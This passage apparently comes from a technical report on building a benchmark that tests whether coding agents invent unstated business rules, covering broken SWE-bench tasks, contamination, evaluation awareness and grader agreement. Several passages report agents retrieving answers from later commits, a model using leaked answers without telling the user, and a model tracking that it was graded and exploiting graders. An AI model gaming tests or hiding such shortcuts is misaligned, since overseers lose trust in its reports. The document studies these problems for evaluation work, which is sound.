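2. Investigator agents studied the flagged tasks several times each. They could run the tests and read the repository, which helped them recognize details that an agent could have inferred from nearby code. A researcher made the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
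3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the task, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates from these two figures that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share would be higher if the filter missed any faults. Aggarwal and Hu's language-model judges flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro tasks and 23% of Verified tasks for overspecified tests alone.

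OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. In the shop, they might look like this:

| Fault | Example in the refund task | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Accepts only the message "Refund window closed" | Fails correct code with other wording |
| Underspecified prompt | Omits the 45-day limit that the tests enforce | Fails agents that don't guess the limit |
| Low-coverage test | Never cancels a shipped order | Passes code with an invented 10% fee |
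| Misleading prompt | States 45 days when the tests expect 30 | Fails agents that follow the request |

One real task with a misleading prompt required a program to write a table of contents in Markdown. The prompt specified the output down to the spacing, and its examples had one leading space. The hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the prompt exactly would fail.

Low test coverage is a fault in an ordinary task, but it can be deliberate in a gap version, because the tests must not check the decision that the requirements leave out.

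Models also pass some of the broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so the best model failed 19.7% of tasks. The engineers' reviews imply that about 24.7% of tasks had a main fault other than low coverage. The best model must have passed at least about 5% of the tasks despite a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading prompt. Some of those passes may come from good inference, but others probably come from lucky guesses or knowledge of the original project.

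### Why these tasks can't serve as gap tasks

Tasks with missing requirements need repair before they can measure whether agents invent rules, even though they already leave information out. An agent could fail a hidden test because it invented a rule, or because it behaved well and the test checks a rule that the test's author invented. An agent that passes may have guessed the unstated detail by luck.

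Unstated details also distort grades on the complete twin, which serves as the fully specified control. If a builder used django-16667 as that control, an agent that sensibly asked what the widget should return would be flagged for asking a needless question. An agent that happened to return "0-0-0" without asking would get a perfect score. Developers who trained a model on these grades would reward it for guessing silently.

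HiL-Bench, whose software tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, checks that a model can solve each task when given all the missing answers. This gives some protection against hidden tests that require unstated details. A task whose tests still required such a detail would often fail the check, but it could pass if the model guessed or remembered the detail.

### Stating, loosening or dropping

There are three main repairs, with very different effects on a measure of invention. Suppose the shop's request omits the 45-day limit but the hidden tests enforce it:

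| Repair | What changes | Effect on measuring invention |
|---|---|---|
| State the detail | The request gains the 45-day limit | Closes the gap and turns the task into the complete twin |
| Loosen the test | The tests stop checking the limit | Keeps the gap open and stops rewarding guesses |
| Drop the task | The task leaves the benchmark | Removes the unfair test, but the gap goes with it |

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found 141 tasks whose main fault was a test requirement that the instructions didn't state. They repaired 119 of them, mostly by briefly stating the exact value, string, order or function signature required. In a task from vuls, a vulnerability scanner, agents followed the instructions and reported an application as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired instructions state that the program removes the `.app` suffix.

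Dan and colleagues require the instructions to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. To validate edited instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote code from them alone, and that code had to pass the hidden tests. After these and other repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that very few unfair tests remain, but it also leaves few chances to observe how agents handle missing information.

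A benchmark builder also has to decide how much to state. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) recommends revealing only the new names that the solution defines and the tests use, or the reverse. On 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks, providing those names with their types, file locations and signatures raised GPT 5.6 Luna's pass rate from 55.9% to 73.5% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 10.3% to 29.4%.

Adding descriptions of the required behaviour lowered Luna's pass rate to 57.4% in one comparison but raised DeepSeek's to 72.1% in another, which used a different format. Each figure comes from a single run per task, so the exact size of each change is uncertain. As judged by a language model, hints that gave names and signatures revealed almost nothing about the solution, while the fuller descriptions revealed a lot.

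If the request in the refund task mentions an error class called `RefundPeriodExpired`, the agent learns that there is a refund period, and the task no longer tests whether it notices that the rule is missing. Tests for the gap version should therefore check payments through functions that already exist.

*Loosening the test* leaves the request alone. For django-16667, a looser test could accept any return value that avoids the crash and makes the form reject the date. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen tests in SWE-bench Verified that two language-model judges had flagged as overspecified. A loosened test had to meet three conditions:

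1. At least one test still fails on the unfixed code.
2. The reference solution passes.
3. Patches that solved the original task still solve it.

The model produced valid repairs for 93 of 108 tasks and declined the other 15. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the strict tests, 61% passed after the repairs. Some of these patches may be wrong, because weaker tests let more code through whether or not the original tests were unfair. When the model was forced to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

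If all the newly passing patches were correct, 28 of the top 30 submissions would change rank, by up to 10 places. Ding found that rankings were stable, but used a different benchmark and removed tests instead of loosening them, so the results don't directly conflict. The top submissions to Verified also probably have similar scores, so a few extra tasks can reorder them.

For a gap version, loosening the tests is usually the best repair, because it stops penalizing agents for choosing differently and keeps the decision open. But the looser tests no longer show which choice the agent made, so the grader still needs probes and the agent's messages to find an undeclared limit.

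Dropping the task is the safest option when a test checks how the reference solution happens to be written. Dan and colleagues dropped 22 such tasks because stating the missing requirements would have given the solution away. However, a benchmark builder who drops every task with missing information also removes the tasks where agents could invent rules, and may conclude from the remaining tasks that agents rarely invent them.

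A benchmark of invented rules will probably need all three repairs: stating coding details such as function names in both versions, removing checks on the missing domain rule from the gap version, and dropping tasks that neither repair can fix. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that leaderboards should publish the hidden requirements in their tests, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. A list of these requirements would also help builders find new gap tasks, because some of them will be domain rules.

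## Contamination from training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks, code or answers in a model's training data. It can raise scores on any benchmark, but it causes an extra problem for one that measures invented rules, because the model may have learned the rule that the builder deleted from the task. Hidden tests that demand unstated details probably favour models that saw the original project during training, as Ding's audit suggested.

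Suppose the shop's code was public before the builder removed the 45-day limit. An agent that writes 45 days without asking anyone or flagging the choice appears to have made a good inference because its code matches the shop's real policy, even though nothing in the request or the files pointed to 45. Its reasoning may also show no sign that it had a decision to make.

Contamination can distort two scores. It raises the share of choices that match the client's, which is meant to measure business knowledge. It may also raise the invention rate, because an agent that would ask an unfamiliar shop about its refund period might not ask a shop it already associates with 45 days. Neither score would then apply to a new customer's private code.

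OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar case. In the task django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django may have added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the Django 4.1 release notes do describe it. An agent could learn a refund period from a public changelog in the same way.

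### Three routes to the missing rule

A model can learn the deleted rule from the original task, which included the sentence the builder later removed. It can also learn the rule from the original repository, for example from the shop's settings file or help page, without seeing the task. Or it may have learned from many other shops that refund periods are often 30 days.

Only the first two routes are strictly contamination, because they carry information about this particular shop. The third carries only general knowledge, and the benchmark should detect when an agent silently applies that knowledge to a shop with no stated policy.

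*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses a broader definition. Its "direct" and "derivative" types, which cover the benchmark's own items and their source material, correspond to the first two routes. It adds a "distributional" type, in which a new item follows a pattern so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning. But it counts prior knowledge as contamination only if that knowledge lets a model reach the score without the capability the score is meant to show. A habit of writing a 30-day limit doesn't let a model do that here, because the main score counts an undeclared limit as invented even when it matches the client's.

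Agents can also find the answer during the run, which Angulo and colleagues call "acquired" contamination. In early runs of *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, agents searched the repository for later commits and retrieved the fix. The working directory's name also revealed the original issue's ID. The researchers removed the later commits and anonymized the directory names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes used leaked answers in coding environments without telling the user, though significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

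### Evidence that models remember SWE-bench Verified

To test for memorization, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the task's description, tests and reference fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details by varying its prompts. One judge model labeled how much task-specific information each answer revealed. For strong cases of memorization, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

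All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the reference fix word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that another fix had added. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so these cases show that memorization happens but not how common it is. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

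In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without access to the repository, while human experts looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't yet contained. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of memorization, because the 65% includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which a model that knows Django well could sometimes work out from the issue.

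They then disguised the repositories without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, renamed files and symbols (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions and rewrote the code around the bug. The share of tasks solved fell for every model:

| Model | Original (%) | Disguised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
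| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with most leakage | 56.7 | 42.3 |

Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models that Chen and colleagues tested on each change separately. Rewording the issue had no effect on two of them and lowered the third's score by 2 points. A benchmark builder who only paraphrases the shop's request will therefore probably leave most of the familiar cues in place.

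The disguise might also make the code harder for anyone to follow, since `LedgerSuite` is an odd name for a set of database queries. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This supports memory as the explanation, but 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks.

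Writing a new task description doesn't prevent a model from reproducing code from the original repository that it saw in training. For *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 186 new specifications based on public projects and had agents build each project offline from an empty folder. They measured how much of the new code also appeared in the original by comparing overlapping sequences of 12 tokens (small units of code such as names and symbols). Claude Fable 5's code overlapped by more than 50% on 30 tasks and by more than 75% on 13 of those. Eight of the 13 models tested had no task above 50%.

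Models didn't consistently succeed more often on high-overlap tasks. Claude Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 points lower on these tasks than on its others, while Claude Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher. Low overlap doesn't rule out contamination, since a model can reproduce a business rule from its training data, such as a 45-day limit, without copying any of the code that enforces it.

### What altered rules reveal

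Changing a rule instead of removing it can show whether a model follows the text or its memory. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, did this with a standard that specifies the layout of a type of digital signature. To produce malformed signatures for testing cryptographic libraries, they made 1,500 altered versions of the standard's formal grammar. Some versions omitted a field, for example, and others reversed the limit on padding length. GPT-5-nano, which was instructed not to change the grammar, then wrote a script to generate messages from each altered version.

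Almost all the scripts ran (99.8%), but 82.5% of the attempts departed from the grammar:

| Result | Share of 1,500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Followed the altered grammar | 17.5% |
| Made the change but miscalculated the padding | 26.8% |
| Made part of the change, where the grammar contradicted itself | 29.3% |
| Made part of the change, for no apparent reason | 18.0% |
| Ignored the change and followed the real standard | 1.1% |
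| Produced output unrelated to any grammar | 7.1% |
| Produced no working script | 0.2% |

The 82.5% therefore overstates how often the model fell back on memory, since much of it comes from arithmetic mistakes and from grammars that no script could fully satisfy. The clear cases of fallback are the 17 scripts (1.1%) that followed the real standard. Some of the partial changes may also be fallback, because the model sometimes left a standard value in place where the grammar had changed it.

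Fallback was more common when only a constraint had changed, occurring in 8 of 99 scripts. Kozyreva and Hoque suggest that these grammars looked so much like the real standard that the model recognized it and overrode the change. A refund policy with one unusual number could have the same effect. But the study covers one small model and one technical format, so its rates are weak evidence of how stronger agents treat business rules. An older benchmark, *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), found a similar problem when the conditions of elementary school questions were subtly changed, with performance falling by more than 50% in some cases.

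For the shop, the builder could change the complete twin's limit from 45 days to 21. The same code would then mean different things in the two versions:

| Limit in the code | Twin states 21 days | Gap version states no period |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | Follows the request | A coincidence |
| 30 days | Breaks a stated rule, probably from habit | Probably a common default |
| 45 days | Breaks a stated rule, probably from memory of this shop | Memory, a leftover clue or a lucky guess |

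An altered rule makes the error easy to prove, because the code contradicts a sentence in the request. However, an agent that correctly writes 21 days in the altered version may still use the original 45 when the request gives no number. Passing the altered version therefore doesn't show that the gap version is free of contamination.

### The original-value test

Comparing public tasks with rewritten ones can detect this kind of recall in the gap versions themselves:

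1. For each public task with a deleted rule, write a second version with the same gap but a new business name, new wording, and new names for files, tables and functions.
2. Run the agent on both versions and keep the runs where it silently adds a rule.
3. In each group, calculate how often the agent's value matches the one in the original public project.

Suppose this produces 100 silent guesses from each group, and 36% match the original value in the public tasks, compared with 9% in the rewritten tasks. The 9% estimates how often the agent would reach the original value through common defaults or luck. The 27-point difference suggests that something specific to the public versions led the agent to the original values.

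A simple model turns this excess into a rate of recall. Let $a$ be the match rate in the public tasks, $b$ the match rate in the rewritten tasks, and $r$ the share of silent guesses in the public tasks that come from memory. If the remaining guesses match as often as those in the rewritten tasks, then

$$a = r + (1-r)b \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{a-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.27}{0.91} \approx 0.30$$

About 30% of the silent guesses in the public tasks would then come from memory. If the guesses are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the excess is roughly 16 to 38 points. If some guesses come from repeated runs of the same task, they are not independent and the interval would be wider.

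The excess doesn't show which of the 36 matching guesses came from memory, or whether the model had seen the task or only the repository. The excess could also come from a leftover clue in the public version, so the builder should base both versions on the same cleaned repository. As a control, the builder can also rewrite some tasks from projects that appeared after the model's training ended. If these show a similar excess, the rewriting is probably responsible.

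The test works best when the original value is unusual. If the original limit were 30 days and 60% of guesses in the rewritten tasks matched it, the same 30% rate of recall would raise the match rate in the public tasks to only 72%, and that 12-point excess would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

Evaluators should also compare how often the agent silently adds a rule in each version. If it does so in 70% of runs on the public version and 50% of runs on the rewritten one, familiarity with the public version may be making the agent less likely to ask about a missing rule, as well as giving it a rule to add.

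*DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that verify chip designs, used a related test. It masked 120 passages in its specifications, had four models try to restore them, and treated low recovery as a sign of low contamination risk. This takes less work than rewriting tasks, but it only tests whether a model can reproduce the wording. A model may fail to restore the sentence about refunds and still produce the number from its training data. If a model does restore a passage, the test can't show whether it could have guessed the text, because there is no rewritten version for comparison.

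### Remedies

*Changing the values* is the easiest remedy. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests agents' memory across several sessions, uses random strings as the required values, so an agent can't get them by remembering the public benchmark. A refund period has to be plausible, but the builder can draw a new one for each run, put it in the twin's request and give it to the simulated client. An agent then gets no credit for remembering the old limit of 45 days. That memory may still keep it from asking, so new values correct the test results better than they correct the invention rate.

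*Holding tasks out* prevents models from training on the benchmark's own items, but according to Angulo and colleagues, it doesn't prevent other forms of contamination. HiL-Bench, for example, keeps some of its tasks private, but a model could still have memorized the answer to a private task based on a public repository.

*Private code* also keeps the repository out of training data, as long as it stays private. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), from Specific Labs, a company that licenses codebases from businesses, tests agents on billing, tax and customer migration. In one task, each business on a platform handles tax in its own way and some customers are exempt. However, the benchmark has only ten tasks, and its 640 runs can't make up for such a small sample. The best agent solved 38.8%, and many of the failures have nothing to do with missing rules. Outsiders also can't inspect the private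 tasks to check whether a rule is really missing from the requirements.

Newly written domains seem the best basis for a benchmark of invented rules. The builder can create a small fictional rental business or clinic, with its own code and policies, then publish some of the tasks for inspection and hold back the rest. The overlap in E2E-SWE shows that the code has to be new as well as the description. New tasks still need an audit. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified, but its later audit of Pro found many broken tasks.

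*Dated releases* add tasks that are newer than a model's training data. Each release is useful only for a short time because new models can have recent knowledge cutoffs. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out in September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026. A new task may also depend on an old rule that the model could have seen in training. For example, a cancellation feature added last month might use a 45-day limit that the shop has published for years.

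Dates can help detect contamination too. *PROBE* (2026), which tests whether agents find bugs that maintainers later fixed, checks whether they favour earlier or later fixes and finds no evidence that they do. According to the paper, the check works only if the model's training cutoff falls within the period that the fixes cover.

### When agents recognize the test

An agent that recognizes a gap test may flag more missing rules than it would in ordinary use, because it expects a grader to reward questions and stated assumptions. The benchmark would then underestimate how often the agent invents rules for real clients.

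Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 provides the most direct evidence. Researchers used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and found that during coding exercises in training, the model often internally represented that it was being graded, usually without mentioning it. They then suppressed this representation in a sample of the exercises where the model was most likely to exploit its graders. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, and its reward for behaviour fell. They found little sign of this awareness in transcripts from real use inside Anthropic.

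This suggests that some flags depend on the model expecting a grader, but the size of the effect on a gap benchmark is unknown. The analysis used a version of the model other than the released one, and the flags concerned minor decisions, so some may have been unnecessary. Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use also reduced the flagging habit, but it lowered awareness of grading only modestly, so other features of the prompts must matter too. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5.1 mentioned being graded more often in agentic coding exercises than in alignment ones, so the problem remains relevant.

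A model trained on a published gap benchmark may also learn that the shop task lacks a refund period and ask about it, without getting better at noticing gaps elsewhere. Comparing flag recall on the public tasks with recall on rewritten versions would detect this, the same way the original-value test detects remembered rules.

The complete twin gives partial protection. An agent that asks more questions whenever it suspects a test should also raise more needless flags in the twin, which lowers the difference between flag recall and the needless-flag rate. But the twin doesn't help if the agent recognizes that the test is about a missing refund period and asks only when the period is missing.

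More realistic tasks should reduce the problem. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, scenarios based on real Claude Code sessions produced the least evaluation awareness, though still more than actual use. A benchmark can use real requests, an ordinary harness and repositories with normal clutter, and mix gap tasks with complete ones. A company can also label gaps and flags in a sample of its own past sessions. If its agent flagged 45% of gaps in the benchmark but only 20% of similar gaps in those sessions, the company should base its plans on the lower figure.

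## Disagreement between graders

When two graders read the same refund function, one can record its 30-day limit as an invented rule while the other records nothing, assuming that every shop has a refund period. If such disagreements are common, an agent's invention rate depends partly on who graded it.

### Three separate judgements

To label a run "invented", a grader has to make three judgements:

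| Judgement | In the refund task | Can running the code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule open? | Do the request, the files or convention determine a refund period? | No |
| Does the code enforce a rule? | Does it refuse a cancellation on day 31? | Usually |
| Did the agent flag it? | Does the closing message state the 30-day limit? | No, but it is a narrow reading task |

Probes will settle most disagreements about whether the code has a limit, but the benchmark needs a policy, set in advance, for grading a limit that the shop can turn off in the settings.

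Graders have to interpret the agent's message to decide whether it flagged the limit, but a probe can make the question very specific. Once a probe shows that refunds stop after 30 days, the grader only has to decide whether the message tells the owner so.

The hardest judgement for graders is whether the requirements left a rule open, and mistakes about it do the most damage. The label applies to every run of a task, so one wrong label in a benchmark of 20 tasks affects 5% of the results. Graders can settle the question before any agent runs if the rule fills the gap that the task's author created. But agents also add rules that nobody anticipated, such as a refusal to refund sale items. Graders first see these rules in working code, where they may seem more natural than they would have in advance.

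### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is rare. For example, if two graders review the same 100 rules and each labels five as invented, but they choose completely different rules, they still agree on 90% of the labels.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each grader uses each label, then

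$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two graders above would agree on 90.5% of the rules by chance, so their kappa is −0.05.

ClarEval provides a real example. Its simulated client uses keywords to decide whether an agent's question asks for a missing detail. To check the keywords, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same 200 questions by their meaning:

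| | GPT-4o: hit | GPT-4o: miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords: hit | 84 | 2 | 86 |
| Keywords: miss | 5 | 109 | 114 |
| Total | 89 | 111 | 200 |

The two methods agreed on 193 questions, or 96.5%. The chance that both would say "hit" is 0.43 × 0.445, and the chance that both would say "miss" is 0.57 × 0.555, which adds up to 0.508. Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.965 - 0.508}{1 - 0.508} \approx 0.93$$

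Agreement between the two methods is very high, largely because the judgement is narrow. Both methods were given the missing detail, such as the sort order, and only had to check whether a question asked for it, not whether anything was missing. Keyword matching failed mainly on unusual wording, such as a question that used "data hygiene" to mean null values. The questions also came from two of the strongest models in the study, which probably phrase them more clearly than most.

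HiL-Bench had similar success with a narrow question. Its simulated client decides whether an agent's question targets a listed gap, and Trinh and colleagues report 97% precision and 91% recall against human labels. A different judge in HiL-Bench, which sorts failures into types, had a kappa of 0.928 with itself across repeated runs. Unlike the comparison with human labels, that figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge that always misclassified a 30-day limit as settled convention would also give the same answer each time.

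### How well judges recognize an open detail

The best evidence on the harder judgement comes from Aggarwal and Hu's study of overspecified tests. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the repository and the task description but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. The models then judged whether every correct fix these developers might write would pass the evaluation tests. This is close to the competent-developers test for open rules, since a "no" means that the tests require a choice that reasonable developers could make differently.

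The judges list what the tests require and mark each item as specified, settled by convention or existing code, or open. They then score the task from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable fix passes. A 3 means the tests require one visible choice among several, such as an exact message, and a 4 means they check how the programmer wrote the fix. The judges flag a task only if both give it at least a 3.

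Aggarwal and Hu validated the judges on tasks with known answers. The overspecified ones came from two human audits, and included tasks that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified because all three annotators thought the tests might reject valid fixes. For the fine ones, all three annotators had found no problem with the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved the task, with differing code. After developing the prompt on 138 tasks, they froze it and scored another 206:

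| Judge | Overspecified tasks flagged | Fine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 89% (100 of 112) | 4% (4 of 94) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 89% (100 of 112) | 4% (4 of 94) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 94% (105 of 112) | 18% (17 of 94) |

The pair did no better than Claude alone. These counts imply that GPT flagged every task that Claude flagged, plus 18 more, of which 13 were fine. Since the judges disagreed only on tasks that GPT alone flagged, the disagreement looks like a difference in strictness rather than random error.

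The two judges' kappa was 0.82 on the validation tasks, but 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified and 0.62 on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The drop is unsurprising, because the validation tasks were clear cases and whole benchmarks include borderline ones. The judges' scores differed by at least two points on 10% to 11% of the benchmark tasks. Nobody has measured the judges' accuracy on borderline cases, and many unanticipated business rules would probably be borderline too.

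There is good evidence that the pair's flags on Verified reflect real problems with the tests. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others, and 61% of the regraded patches passed once Claude had loosened the flagged tests. In a stricter comparison, Claude received the tests without the judges' findings and could decline to change them. It left all 79 unflagged tasks unchanged and produced valid repairs for 82 of the 108 flagged ones. But Claude was also one of the judges, so this comparison partly repeats its earlier verdict.

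Some of the labels may be wrong. The pair flagged four tasks that were labeled fine, and the tests for all four require a specific choice that the description leaves open, such as an exact error message. Almost every top submission happened to make that choice. A benchmark of invented rules can't label its tasks this way, because a shared habit would count as a settled rule, as it would with a panel of models.

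The judges also couldn't see the repository, where an existing convention might settle a detail. When they saw the original fix, their kappa on the development tasks rose from 0.78 to 0.87, but their accuracy didn't measurably change. Graders who know the shop's real policy might likewise agree more without judging more accurately, so it seems best to hide the 45-day limit from anyone deciding whether the request leaves the period unspecified.

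### Correcting for judge error

If a judge's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the overall result. Let $t$ be the true invention rate, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false-flag rate. The judge reports a share $r$ of the real inventions and a share $f$ of everything else, so the observed rate is $rt + f(1-t)$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{r - f}$$

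Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with error rates estimated from a human-labeled sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the judge does better than chance.

Take the observed invention rate of 50% from the worked score:

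| Error rates | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges must flag | (0.50 − 0.04) / (0.89 − 0.04) | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | (0.50 − 0.18) / (0.94 − 0.18) | 42% |

The same observed rate can imply different true rates, depending on the grader. If the true rate were 50%, the pair of graders would report about 47% and GPT alone 56%. The error rates behind these figures come from a related task, judging whether tests are overspecified, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

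The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates. With 100 independent runs and the pair's validation results, the method that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 66%, compared with 40% to 60% before the correction.

A judge's error rates have to be measured on the same unit as the benchmark's result, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns in a study of judges for transaction agents. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 4% of supported rules, and each run contains ten of them. If its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one rule in 34% of the runs that contain no invention. With an 18% error rate per rule, that share rises to 86%. A benchmark that reports the share of runs with an invented rule therefore needs error rates measured on whole runs.

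A judge with low recall causes the opposite problem, an observed rate that is too low. If it catches one invented rule in five and never raises a false flag, an observed rate of 4% means a true rate of 20%. Without human labels, an observed rate near zero is almost no evidence about the true rate. A judge could easily have low recall if it accepts 30-day limits without checking them against the requirements.

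The correction is least reliable when comparing agents. Suppose agent A invents a rule in 50% of runs and agent B in 60%. A writes its rules as plain conditions, and the judge detects 90% of them. B puts its rules in database queries, and the judge detects only 60%. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the runs without an invented rule, the observed rates are 47.5% for A and 38% for B. Correcting both with the judge's error rates on A gives 50% for A and 39% for B, so B appears to invent rules less often than A when it actually does so more often.

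Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than another's, and applying the same correction to both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. People should therefore label a sample of runs from every agent in a benchmark, at least until the judge's error rates are shown to be similar across agents.

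### Graders that invent rules

Graders can also invent requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had a language model write tests for small Python functions. In one condition, the prompt contained only a short ticket and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also listed the rules the function must follow.

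Eight tasks were to rebuild functions from Python's standard library under different names, and code counted as correct if it behaved like the real library. The tests rejected correct code in 23 of 34 checks (68%) without the rules and in none with them. The tickets deliberately omitted details such as how to treat extra spaces, so the tester decided these itself and then failed code that handled them differently.

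On three other tasks, the tester without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks. One function turned positive integers into spreadsheet column names. Three independently written test suites all required it to raise an error for zero, although the specification did not. Running the tester again would not have exposed this mistake.

The 68% comes from 17 correct programs, each checked twice, and isn't a general rate. On another six tasks based on published standards, the tester rejected no correct code even without the rules. The finding still shows that a competent model can turn a missing rule into a false requirement.

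*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports the same fault in models that read code instead of writing tests. Five models often rejected correct solutions to short programming problems. Of 4,190 explanations for these rejections, 14.1% cited a requirement that was not in the problem.

More elaborate prompts often made the reviewers stricter. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct HumanEval solutions when it answered only yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it also had to propose a fix. The effect was weaker for some models, and one became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain its answer. All five models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the risk that a judge asked to find and fix problems will report ones that don't exist.

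In the refund task, a grader who assumes that every shop needs a refund period may accept an agent's 30-day limit as convention, or may fault an agent that adds no limit for forgetting one. A language-model judge may well have picked up this assumption from the same kind of code as the agent. Its errors would then hide the inventions that agents make most often.

### Comparing the remedies

A written list of rules, fixed before any agent runs, is probably the most useful remedy. It should label each rule as stated, recoverable, settled by convention or open, and give the rule's source. Graders can then check the code against the list instead of relying on memory of what shops usually do. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) proposes a related two-step prompt, in which the model lists the obligations in the requirement and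 then checks the code against each one.

A model can draft the list of rules, but a person has to check it. When Haeri and Ghelichi had a model derive the rules from the ticket alone, the resulting tests caught only 47% of the faulty programs. Asking the model to prioritize errors and boundaries raised this to 100%, but the tests then rejected correct code in 33% of checks. One made-up rule required Roman numerals to be in capitals. People had to add or correct only five rules across eight tasks.

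No list will cover every rule that agents add. When a new rule appears, such as the refusal to refund sale items, graders should classify it, add it to the list and apply the same decision to every agent's runs. A weak judge may also misapply a good list. With GPT-4o-mini as the tester on the standard-library tasks, the rules reduced false rejections only from 47% to 35%.

Domain experts are the best people to decide which rules convention settles, although they can mistake their own company's policy for a universal one. Their time is expensive, so it makes sense to have them judge whether a rule is left open and to use code to check whether a program enforces it.

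Using judges from several model families seems an obvious way to avoid shared mistakes, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $k = 9$ and $\rho = 0.391$, that is 2.18 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a ten-judge panel at 3.51 votes and finds that judges from different families did not make less correlated errors than judges from the same one. Neither paper studied invented rules. A second judge can still help by exposing a difference in strictness, as GPT-6.1 Sol did, but a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

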